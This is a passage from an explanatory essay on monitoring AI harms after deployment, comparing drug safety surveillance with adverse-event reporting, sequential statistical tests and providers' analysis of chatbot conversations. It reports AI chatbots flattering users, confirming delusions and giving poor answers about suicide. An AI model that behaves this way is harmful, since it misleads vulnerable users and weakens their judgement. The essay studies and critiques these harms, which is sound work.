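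A single doctor can notice a gap that wide. Among ten mothers who took the drug, the chance of two or more affected babies is about 62% if the rate is 20%, but only about 1% if the rate is 1.5%. The injuries were also so unusual that doctors looked for an explanation. They still took four years to find it, partly because no country had a good system for pooling their suspicions. In 1964, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, which collected the reports that Evans and colleagues analysed.

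Rofecoxib was a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel (Bresalier et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2005).

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a heart attack, stroke or similar event | 46 | 26 |
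| Years of follow-up, added over all patients | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Events per 100 patients per year | 1.50 | 0.78 |

A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would have seen one or two such events in a year instead of about one, and nobody notices a difference that small. The sample-size formula given earlier for harm rates implies that a study needs about 3,400 people in each group for a year to detect it, which is close to what the trial had. The patients couldn't know either, because about 0.78 / 1.50 = 52% of the events among those taking rofecoxib would have happened without it.

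An earlier trial, VIGOR, had already found signs of a risk. Among its roughly 8,000 patients, 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on another painkiller, naproxen. But the trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen protected the heart. After the withdrawal, Graham and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2005) used the records of 1.4 million patients to estimate that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Thalidomide injured far fewer people, but individual doctors could recognise the injuries it caused.

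### How much goes unreported

Doctors report distinctive injuries, such as those caused by thalidomide, more often than other reactions, but not reliably. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir's review, found that the median share of reactions left unreported was 94% overall and 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. The 95% figure mentioned earlier for serious reactions came from hospital studies, and the figure for general practice was 80%.

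Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, is among the most distinctive drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme. It also cites a single Australian centre where staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, so local habits seem to affect reporting a great deal.

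If doctors failed to report 94% of cases for every drug and event, the proportional reporting ratio would rest on fewer cases but wouldn't be biased. Uneven reporting does bias it, and people are least likely to report harms that have a familiar explanation. Suppose a painkiller doubles the share of heart attacks among its users' medical problems, but doctors are half as likely to report a heart attack in someone taking it because they put it down to age. The two effects cancel, and the ratio stays at 1.

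### Which AI harms reports can reveal

Adverse event reports should work best for AI harms that, like the birth defects caused by thalidomide, are otherwise rare, appear soon after use, and are strange enough to make someone ask what happened.

| Harm | What the person sees | Could reports reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells users to stop taking their medicine | A plainly dangerous answer | Probably, if users recognise the danger |
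| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | An exciting discovery | Yes, but relatives may have to report it |
| Software rejects older applicants more often | One more rejection | Only if people report rejections and someone compares age groups |
| An assistant suggests lower pay to women | A sensible number | No, unless users report the numbers themselves |
| A pupil gradually loses the ability to write | Good marks, for now | Hardly ever |

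AI has one advantage over medicine in that a user who reports a chatbot's answer can attach the conversation, whereas a tablet leaves no record of what it did to the patient. When the harm is visible in the answer, such as an instruction to stop taking insulin, a single report can therefore contain most of the evidence. For the pay advice, the conversation shows only what one user was told, and detecting the harm also requires the answers given to other users.

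### Proposals for AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed proposal for a government system. It examines 11 American reporting systems, covering subjects from vaccines to data breaches, and recommends two tiers for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches, and anyone could volunteer reports of less serious harm. To encourage honesty, the law would protect companies that reported promptly from some penalties, unless they had been wilfully negligent. American aviation already does this for pilots who report their own mistakes. Existing agencies would receive the reports in their own fields, so a fault in an AI medical device would go to the drug regulator.

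*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends much the same combination. It also recommends starting with a short compulsory list and expanding it as regulators learn, because broad criteria have overwhelmed some earlier systems with trivial reports. According to the report, compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with some reactions to vaccines, and the system is likely to work best for risks that companies themselves want to fix. A footnote adds that reporting is no substitute for randomised trials or large studies, as the rofecoxib case also showed.

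A short list of severe events makes sense for a regulator with few staff, but it leaves the reporting of most diffuse harms to volunteers, who may not know about them. Gailmard and colleagues concede that starting narrowly excludes existing risks such as bias, though they say this doesn't make those risks less important.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, which Jessica Dai and three colleagues revised in June 2026, proposes a three-part mechanism and focuses more on what happens to reports after they arrive.

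1. **Individual reporting.** People affected by one particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
2. **Aggregation.** Whoever runs the mechanism combines the reports over time to find out how the system behaves.
3. **Action.** Certain findings lead to a response, such as going back to an earlier version of a model.

The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the reporting mechanism. The paper compares two American systems to show why aggregating reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to answer it. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but according to the paper, no known enforcement action or law has come from them. Staff who run VAERS, the national vaccine system, instead look for events that people report unusually often, and have discovered several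 side effects that way.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In the paper's main AI example, users reported problems without any formal reporting system. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that the model flattered them. Some posted conversations in which it had encouraged people to stop taking medication or agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week later.

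This was close to an ideal case for reporting. The change affected nearly everyone at once, and people who had used the previous version a few days earlier could compare the two from memory. The answers were also funny or alarming enough to share. Likes and reposts on Twitter crudely aggregated the reports by showing how many people had the same complaint. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering every month for a year, users would have had no sudden change to complain about, though the flattery might have influenced them just as much.

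Other complaints from the same period had less effect. People on Reddit described relatives who had developed what they called spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT, often starting weeks before the update. National magazines and newspapers reported the stories, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* found no comparable response from OpenAI. This was probably because the problem was harder to fix. The paper speculates that Reddit threads and magazine features also made it easier to treat each case as an exception, because they tell one person's story at a time.

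### Testing reports as they arrive

A regulator who waits for a year of reports before looking for patterns may act a year late, but running an ordinary statistical test after every report will sooner or later produce a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues avoid both problems with the test described earlier, which compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The best version of the test works like a series of bets.

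1. List the groups to watch, and work out each one's share, *μ*, of everyone the system could have harmed.
2. Choose how over-represented a group must be to cause concern. Call this multiple *β*.
3. Give each group an imaginary stake of $1. As each report arrives, bet part of every stake that the report comes from that group.
4. Raise the alarm when any stake reaches the number of groups divided by the false-alarm rate that the regulator will accept.

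After each report, the stake changes according to

new stake = old stake × [1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*)]

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, *λ*, lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adjusts it as reports come in.

Take a group that makes up 10% of users, with *β* = 1.5 and, for simplicity, *λ* fixed at 0.5. A report from the group multiplies its stake by 1.425, and any other report multiplies it by 0.925. If the group sends exactly 15% of the reports, the average multiplier is

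0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1

so the bets make no money on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290, however often anyone looks. With 29 groups, the chance of even one false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

If the group instead sends 30% of the reports, its stake grows by about 5% with each report and should pass $290 after roughly 110 reports. Watching 115 groups would raise the threshold to $1,150, but reaching it takes fewer than 30 extra reports because the stake grows exponentially. This makes it practical to watch many groups at once.

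The basic version of the test assumes that reports arrive independently and that their mix stays the same over time, though Dai and colleagues explain that other versions can relax this. An alarm is evidence of extra harm only if the group's members aren't much readier to report than everyone else.

Dai and colleagues replayed the 2021 VAERS reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex. With *β* = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

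The result is impressive, but the researchers had the benefit of hindsight and knew to look for myocarditis. At the time, doctors' case reports would have had to suggest it first. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so a regulator would still have needed background rates to work out how many cases the vaccine had added.

### Reporting an outcome without knowing about a wrong

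The second experiment matters more for diffuse harms. In 2021 journalists at The Markup controlled for applicants' finances and still found racial gaps in American mortgage approvals. A refused applicant doesn't know whether the bank would have approved someone of another race with the same finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether reports from refused applicants could have exposed these gaps.

They used 2019 records from three large lenders, with about 183,000 refused applications, and defined the harm as refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. There were no real complaints to analyse, so they simulated three kinds of reporting. In the first, people with healthier finances were more likely to report; in the second, everyone refused a loan reported it; and in the third, people with worse finances were more likely to report. The table gives the results of the betting test, averaged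 over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who reports | Reports before the first alarm (*β* = 1.2) | Harm rate of the flagged group, relative to average | Reports before the first alarm (*β* = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 |

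The middle row matters most because it shows that the test can work even when nobody suspects discrimination. Applicants reported only that they had been turned down, whether or not the refusal was fair, and the test still identified a group that suffered unfair refusals 65% more often than average. If only a random 5% of refused applicants reported, the mix of groups would be the same, but it would take longer to collect 519 reports.

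When every refused applicant reported, one group sent 2.3 times as many reports per unfair refusal as the average. With *β* = 1.2, a flagged group's harm rate is then guaranteed only to be at least 1.2 / 2.3 = 0.52 times the average, which is no evidence of extra harm. The test found badly affected groups because of how refusals were distributed in these data, and it might not do so elsewhere. In the third simulation, a quicker but less rigorous version once wrongly flagged groups whose average harm rate was only 1.05 times the norm. An alarm should therefore lead someone to examine the applicants' finances before accusing the bank.

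The same approach could help the job applicant with forty rejections. Applicants could report every rejection by a particular screening program, and an outside body could compare age groups or ethnic groups. But applicants would have to know which program had screened them, and someone would have to know who else had applied. American law requires lenders to publish data on mortgage applications, but employers publish nothing comparable.

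The woman who received lower pay advice has no refusal to report, but she could report the salary the assistant suggested. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes FairFare, a project that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Drivers had long suspected that the companies underpaid them, and the combined figures helped them organise and influenced legislation. A similar project could ask men and women to submit the salaries that an assistant suggested. Because participants' jobs would differ, the project would need many more answers than an audit does, but it would cover the assistant as people actually use it, with their own wording and history.

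### No fixed product and no fixed dose

Every 25-milligram tablet of rofecoxib contained the same dose of the same drug, but two people who name "ChatGPT" in adverse event reports may have used different models. One may also have sent three messages while the other talked to it every night for a year.

Software can record much of this automatically. A report form inside the app could attach the model version, the date and the length of use, which would be more precise than a patient's memory of which pills they took. The test can then treat each version as a group. Dai and colleagues make this point about medicines, where grouping reports by batch could reveal a badly made batch. Splitting reports among many versions leaves fewer for each, so rare harms would take longer to find. Automatic recording also works less well when a company builds its product on someone else's model, because the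 form may not record which model it is and the user may not know.

### No trained reporters

McBride could suspect thalidomide because he delivered many babies and knew what was normal, whereas most chatbot users see only their own conversations. Doctors are also trained to report, and even they often fail to. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their earlier review found a strong link between under-reporting and doctors' knowledge and attitudes. Users of a free app seem unlikely to be more diligent than doctors.

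One answer is to recruit people who see many users. A teacher with 150 pupils, or a psychiatrist whose patients keep mentioning the same chatbot, is in a position similar to McBride's. Hospitals have tried this with AI scribes, which write notes of medical appointments. Clinicians report mistakes as they correct the notes, and a hospital that combines their comments can discover, for instance, that the scribe often mishandles medicines that patients take on a schedule. Ordinary users also know things that a developer doesn't, such as how an answer sounds in their dialect or whether it would work in their job. None of this helps when even an expert can't see the harm, as would be the case with the pay advice.

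### False and coordinated reports

Anyone can report an AI system, and a language model can write a thousand plausible complaints in minutes. Far fewer could create a false signal. Suppose the model in the first example had only 10 genuine reports of the event out of 2,000, the same share as its rivals. About thirty false ones would raise the ratio from 1 to almost 4. A company could also hide a real signal. If 40 of its 2,000 reports mentioned the event, 6,000 extra reports about trivial matters would lower the share to 0.5% and the ratio to 1.

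Dai and colleagues give a formula that allows for false reports. Let *f* be how often unharmed members of a group report, and *t* how often harmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for all users. If the group is over-represented by at least a factor of *β*, then

harm rate in the group ≥ (*β* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

With *β* = 1.5, *f* = 1 and *t* = 2, at least half the group must have suffered harm. But if *f* is 1.5, the minimum falls to zero, because false reports alone could explain the excess. The regulator can't learn *f* from the reports.

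The body that collects reports can check a random sample of them. A provider can usually confirm whether a conversation took place, and reports that arrive in a burst with similar wording are suspicious. If a signal leads only to an investigation, a campaign of false reports would waste investigators' time but would not get a good product banned. These are reasonable defenses against crude attacks, but they are less convincing against patient attackers who hold real conversations with a model, coax it into bad answers and report those.

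Companies may also distort the record. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug manufacturers disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. An AI company that ran its own reporting system would have the conversations, the usage figures and the power to fix the model, but it could also ignore what it found or keep it secret. An outside body would be freer to publish but might not last. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised for checking couriers' pay, no longer exists. An outside body would also lack usage figures, and Gailmard and colleagues list access to them among the problems their proposal leaves unsolved.

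## Monitoring of real use by AI providers

AI providers have the conversations themselves and a count of how many took place, both of which outside reporting bodies lack. A provider can search the conversations for harm without waiting for anyone to complain. Drug regulators call this kind of search active surveillance. When an AI provider searches its own system's conversations or actions, it is usually called usage monitoring.

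### How Sentinel searches health records

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Congress required the FDA, the US drug regulator, to build a system for searching health records. The FDA started the project, Sentinel, in 2008 and launched the full version in February 2016. Before Sentinel, the FDA could generally search the records of only one healthcare system at a time.

1. The FDA fills in a standard program with a drug, an outcome, a comparison group and a period.
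2. The program goes to Sentinel's data partners, such as health insurers, which all keep their records in the same format.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own records and returns the results. The records stay where they are.
4. The FDA combines the results.

The Sentinel Initiative says reusable programs let partners respond within weeks. According to its *What's Happening with Sentinel*, about 138.7 million people's records are currently gaining new data, and more than 120 drug studies have contributed to FDA decisions or discussions since 2016. If 1 in 300 of those people takes a drug, it has about 460,000 users. That is enough to detect a rise in some illness from 0.10% to 0.12%, though people who take the drug may still differ from those who don't.

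Sentinel hasn't replaced adverse event reports. A routine query starts with a named drug and a named outcome, so somebody has to suspect a link first.

The system works because an insurer's records contain both the prescription and the later hospital bill. An AI equivalent would need records of what an assistant told each person and what happened to that person afterwards, and a way to match the two. AI companies have the first set of records. Employers, tax offices and hospitals have parts of the second, but nobody routinely matches these to the conversations. So far, companies have mostly searched conversations without records of what happened afterwards.

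### How Clio searches conversations

The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic designed it so that staff could find patterns in millions of conversations without reading any of them. It has four main steps.

1. **Summarise.** Anthropic's model, Claude, reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary software records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
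2. **Cluster.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups. It places a set number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. **Label.** Claude reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a description.
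4. **Suppress small groups.** The software deletes any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Staff see only the remaining descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio put 94% in the right category, while random guessing would get 5% right. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

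Clio can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and banned the accounts. Clio can also reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, which an audit can't do.

The fourth step limits what Clio can find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, a problem that affected fewer than 1 in 20,000 conversations would not appear in the results from a sample of a million.

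The lower pay advice would survive that step and still go unnoticed. Clio would group these conversations under a title like "advice on salary negotiation", and the description would not mention a gap. To find the gap, staff would have to ask Claude to record each user's sex and the salary it suggested. If salaries vary as much as in the earlier example, staff would need about 9,800 conversations with each sex. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is about pay, they would have to search about 196 million conversations, at a cost of roughly $96,000. A large provider could easily afford this, but the result would be hard to interpret because men and women also ask about different jobs. Replaying the same requests under different names, as OpenAI did in its study of stereotypes, would give a clearer answer, but both methods require someone to think of checking for a pay gap first.

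### Conversations that could distort a user's view of reality

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published search for a subtle harm. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three ways an assistant could weaken people's control over their own lives. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates of severe cases.

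| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's view of reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user's value judgements | The user hands over moral decisions systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Even at a rate as low as 1 in 1,300 (0.076%), a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this daily. Milder problems were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions,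 compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because the researchers could not see what users believed before, what they truly valued or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who could override a patient's wishes by controlling the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, though most doctors don't. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a message to an ex-partner may send it, rewrite it or delete it.

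Some users did show signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In another 0.018%, a user had done something out of line with their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely minimum, since people who regret a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. But the figures may include people whose delusions would have grown just as fast without Claude. The study had no comparison group, and users usually sought the validation themselves.

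Sharma and colleagues also applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This is the study's most important result for detecting diffuse harm, because a company that looked for problems among its worst-rated conversations would tend to miss these conversations.

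The ratings also differed by type of apparent harm: people who had acted against their own values gave poor ratings, because they knew something had gone wrong, while people who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. A complaints system could therefore work for someone who regrets sending a message to an ex-partner. Someone who thinks an assistant has helped them uncover a conspiracy is unlikely to report it, because the chance of noticing in the reporting equation is close to zero for the people whose judgement has suffered most.

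User ratings can make the problem worse if a company also trains its models on them. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit bad behaviour from Claude, choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The scoring model therefore didn't favour disempowering answers, as users appear to, but it did little to reduce them.

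The evidence from ratings has limits. Few users rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. In the same data, distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

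### Flattery in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, the user wanted advice on what to do in their own life. Just over a quarter of those conversations concerned health and wellness, and about as many concerned work and careers.

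An automatic grader judged whether Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or praised users more than the facts justified. It found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when a user pushed back against its first answer, and users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships. Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

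Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back in these ways, and trained new models on them. To test these models, researchers gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the new conversations. Still, Anthropic did three things that no outside method covered so far can do together: it found a problem that few users would report, worked out when it happened, and measured it again in the next model.

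Thousands of the conversations were about careers, but the study would not have caught the lower pay advice because the grader checked only for flattery, and suggesting $58,800 isn't flattery.

### Estimating poor answers about suicide

Providers' figures can also help outsiders estimate harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm rose while the harm rate fell, but their estimate depends almost entirely on one company's data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues built on that figure in five steps.

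1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025.
2. About 18% of them were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell to about 60% over the two years. Dividing by its share gives the American users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
4. Taking 0.15% of these gives about 51,000 at-risk conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. Over all the weeks, this makes about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
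5. OpenAI's tests suggest that ChatGPT gave poor answers about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates to all chatbots gives 2.4 million conversations with poor answers in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025.

With these totals, the harm rate falls from 60% to 33%. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, that year divides roughly as follows.

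| Part of 2025 | At-risk conversations | Share with poor answers | Conversations with poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.6 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August and September | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

About four-fifths of the poor answers came before August. On these figures, the monthly number peaked at about 650,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December. The December number was about the same as in January 2024, when only a seventh as many Americans used chatbots each week. The yearly totals don't show this fall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

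Several assumptions could overturn the result.

- **The 0.15% applied throughout.** OpenAI published it in October 2025. If the figure was 0.30% in 2024, there were 4.8 million conversations with poor answers that year, and the total fell in 2025.
- **The 60% applied from January 2024.** OpenAI gave no figures for models older than GPT-4o. If the true rate for 2024 was 30%, answers got slightly worse overall in 2025.
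- **Other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT.** If the others had about a third of the conversations and stayed at 60%, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 42% and the total about 5 million.
- **The test conversations were typical.** OpenAI chose difficult ones. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in real conversations, both totals would be ten times too high. The rate would still have fallen, provided that the newer models improved as much on easy conversations as on hard ones.
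- **Each weekly user counts once.** Someone who uses two chatbots counts twice in step 3, which may be why 243 million is about 70% of the American population. Someone who has several at-risk conversations in a week counts only once.

The fall in the rate is probably real, because it relies mainly on the large improvement in OpenAI's tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that acceptable answers about suicide rose from 77% to 91% with the October update alone. The rise in the yearly total is less certain. Neither number is a count of people physically harmed, because a poor answer doesn't always lead to an injury.

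### What conversation logs leave out

The most obvious gap, as in the pay-advice example, is information about what happened later. Anthropic's personal guidance study could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Only 22% of users mentioned seeking support elsewhere. The disempowerment study also treated each conversation separately, so a user who grew more dependent over fifty conversations would appear as fifty unrelated people.

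Logs rarely contain reliable information about who the users are. Some users mention their age or sex, and providers could use a model to estimate these for others from how they write, but the users whose age or sex can be determined may not be typical. If older users mention their age mainly when they discuss their health, comparing age groups will partly mean comparing health questions with everything else.

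People who never used the system are the hardest to find. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. If Claude tells a user that her husband is clearly a narcissist, he may lose his marriage without learning that a chatbot contributed. The log contains only his wife's description of him. Job applicants are in a similar position when an employer's software uses a general-purpose model to score them, since they have no account with the model's provider. The first Clio study and the disempowerment study did not cover such software, because both used only consumer conversations.

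### Linking conversations to outcomes

Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments connect three kinds of information: which industries and products use a model, how people use those products, and what happens to people and society. They list figures that governments could request, including the volume of AI use by region, industry and purpose, such as screening CVs. A government could compare these figures with its own statistics on pay or employment.

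Such requests have precedents. Payment companies give the UK's Office for National Statistics summaries of their data, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the office compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues prefer compulsory disclosure of safety-critical information, because voluntary schemes may attract mainly companies with the least to hide.

Regional comparisons protect privacy well but dilute the effect. Suppose a fifth of the women in a region ask the assistant about pay, and half of those end up with 2% less. Women's average pay in the region falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 2% = 0.2%. One large employer moving in could easily change that average by more.

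Matching records person by person would be much more sensitive. Volunteers could let a trusted body match a provider's records of how they used its assistant with a tax office's records of what they earned, and publish only the totals. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical, however, and they would have to agree before anyone knew what the data might reveal about them.

More recent proposals are more modest. Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they have received advice from Claude. In its summary of the disempowerment study, it also calls for following users across several conversations and for randomised trials. Interviews would reveal whether someone took a job or left a partner, which logs don't record. They would work less well for people who still hold the false belief, and they can't uncover a gap that the interviewee has no way of seeing.

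Someone also has to decide which questions to ask. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models* argues that the US may need a new agency, because a fault in one model can cause harm in many industries at once, but each existing regulator oversees only one industry. In a system like Sentinel, the new agency would play the FDA's role and send the same query to every provider.

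### Legal duties and outside auditors

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after they go on sale. Like the duty to report incidents, this requirement will have little effect before December 2027. Measure 3.5 of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a similar commitment for the most capable general-purpose models.

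Both texts let the company choose its method of analysis, so two providers could comply in such different ways that nobody could compare their results. The code also concentrates on severe risks, such as mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. A study like the one by Sharma and colleagues could count as monitoring for manipulation, but a company monitoring only for these risks would have no reason to compare the salaries its assistant suggests to men and women.

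The United States has no equivalent law, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The six companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that describes the underlying accord as nonbinding.

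How much this helps with diffuse harms will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor who reviews only a company's procedures can confirm that a monitoring team exists. To find the lower pay advice, the auditor would need to run new analyses of the conversation data and think to check advice about pay.

### Privacy and the size of groups

Some users will object to any analysis of their conversations, even by software. Anthropic responds that its staff see only descriptions of large groups. In 2026 it gave specialists at Imperial College London the descriptions from three studies, two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, and asked them to identify users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the specialists could not identify anyone, though they linked one group to a popular open-source software project.

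This is good evidence that the published descriptions are safe. But the test didn't cover the raw conversations, which the company still holds, or the kind of matched records needed to trace outcomes.

Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which would also hide more harms. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a problem as common as severe reality distortion would appear about 190 times, so it would be visible with a minimum of 50 but not with a minimum of 500. The company could compensate by analysing a larger sample, which would cost little at Clio's prices.

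### Mistakes by the models that do the reading

When a harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce most of the apparent cases. Suppose 450 of 1.5 million conversations (0.03%) are severe. A classifier that catches 90% of them finds 405. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others, it adds about 750 false cases. The measured rate would then be 0.077%, almost exactly what Sharma and colleagues reported for reality distortion, but nearly two-thirds of the flagged conversations would not be severe.

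These error rates are hypothetical, but the published checks don't rule them out. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but a one-level error can mean labeling a moderate case severe. The first filter also missed some harm, discarding about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their figures as precise.

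Descriptions of groups are an even less reliable measure of how common a harm is. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there is none. The instructions also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so it can describe legal help as "uncredentialed legal advice". The 94% accuracy figure applies to the topics of conversations, not to judgements about how Claude behaved. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to count problems and open-ended groups only to understand them.

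Researchers can catch some of these errors by testing their questions on public conversations or ones that users have agreed to share. A blind spot that the grader shares with the model it is grading is harder to correct. If Claude suggests $58,800 as a salary for a woman, it will probably also rate that figure as sensible when it reviews the advice.

### Whether outsiders can trust a provider's findings

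A provider that searches for harm may find reasons to change a popular product, or evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that companies under commercial pressure put off dealing with slow harms the longest, because these take months to appear and are hard to attribute. The paper cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release.

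Companies also choose what to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations collected from other sources. If a company withholds a finding, the public may learn of it only from an insider.

The companies do publish some unflattering results. Anthropic voluntarily reported that users like the conversations most likely to mislead them, and that a quarter of its relationship advice was sycophantic. But outsiders can't tell whether the company withheld worse results.

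*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes one remedy Anthropic has tried. In spring 2026, the company let teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. The teams could publish whatever they found, and Anthropic could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. The Stanford team found that more than half the conversations involved work that had real consequences for others or would be hard to undo, a larger share than earlier research had suggested.

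The arrangement is an improvement, but it isn't an independent check. Anthropic picked partners it already knew, paid for the analysis, ran it on its own computers and made the final decision on what to share. The outside teams never saw any conversations, so they couldn't easily tell when Claude had misunderstood a question. In the Oxford study, Anthropic deleted all the answers to one question because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. That was probably the right decision, but the Oxford team couldn't verify it.

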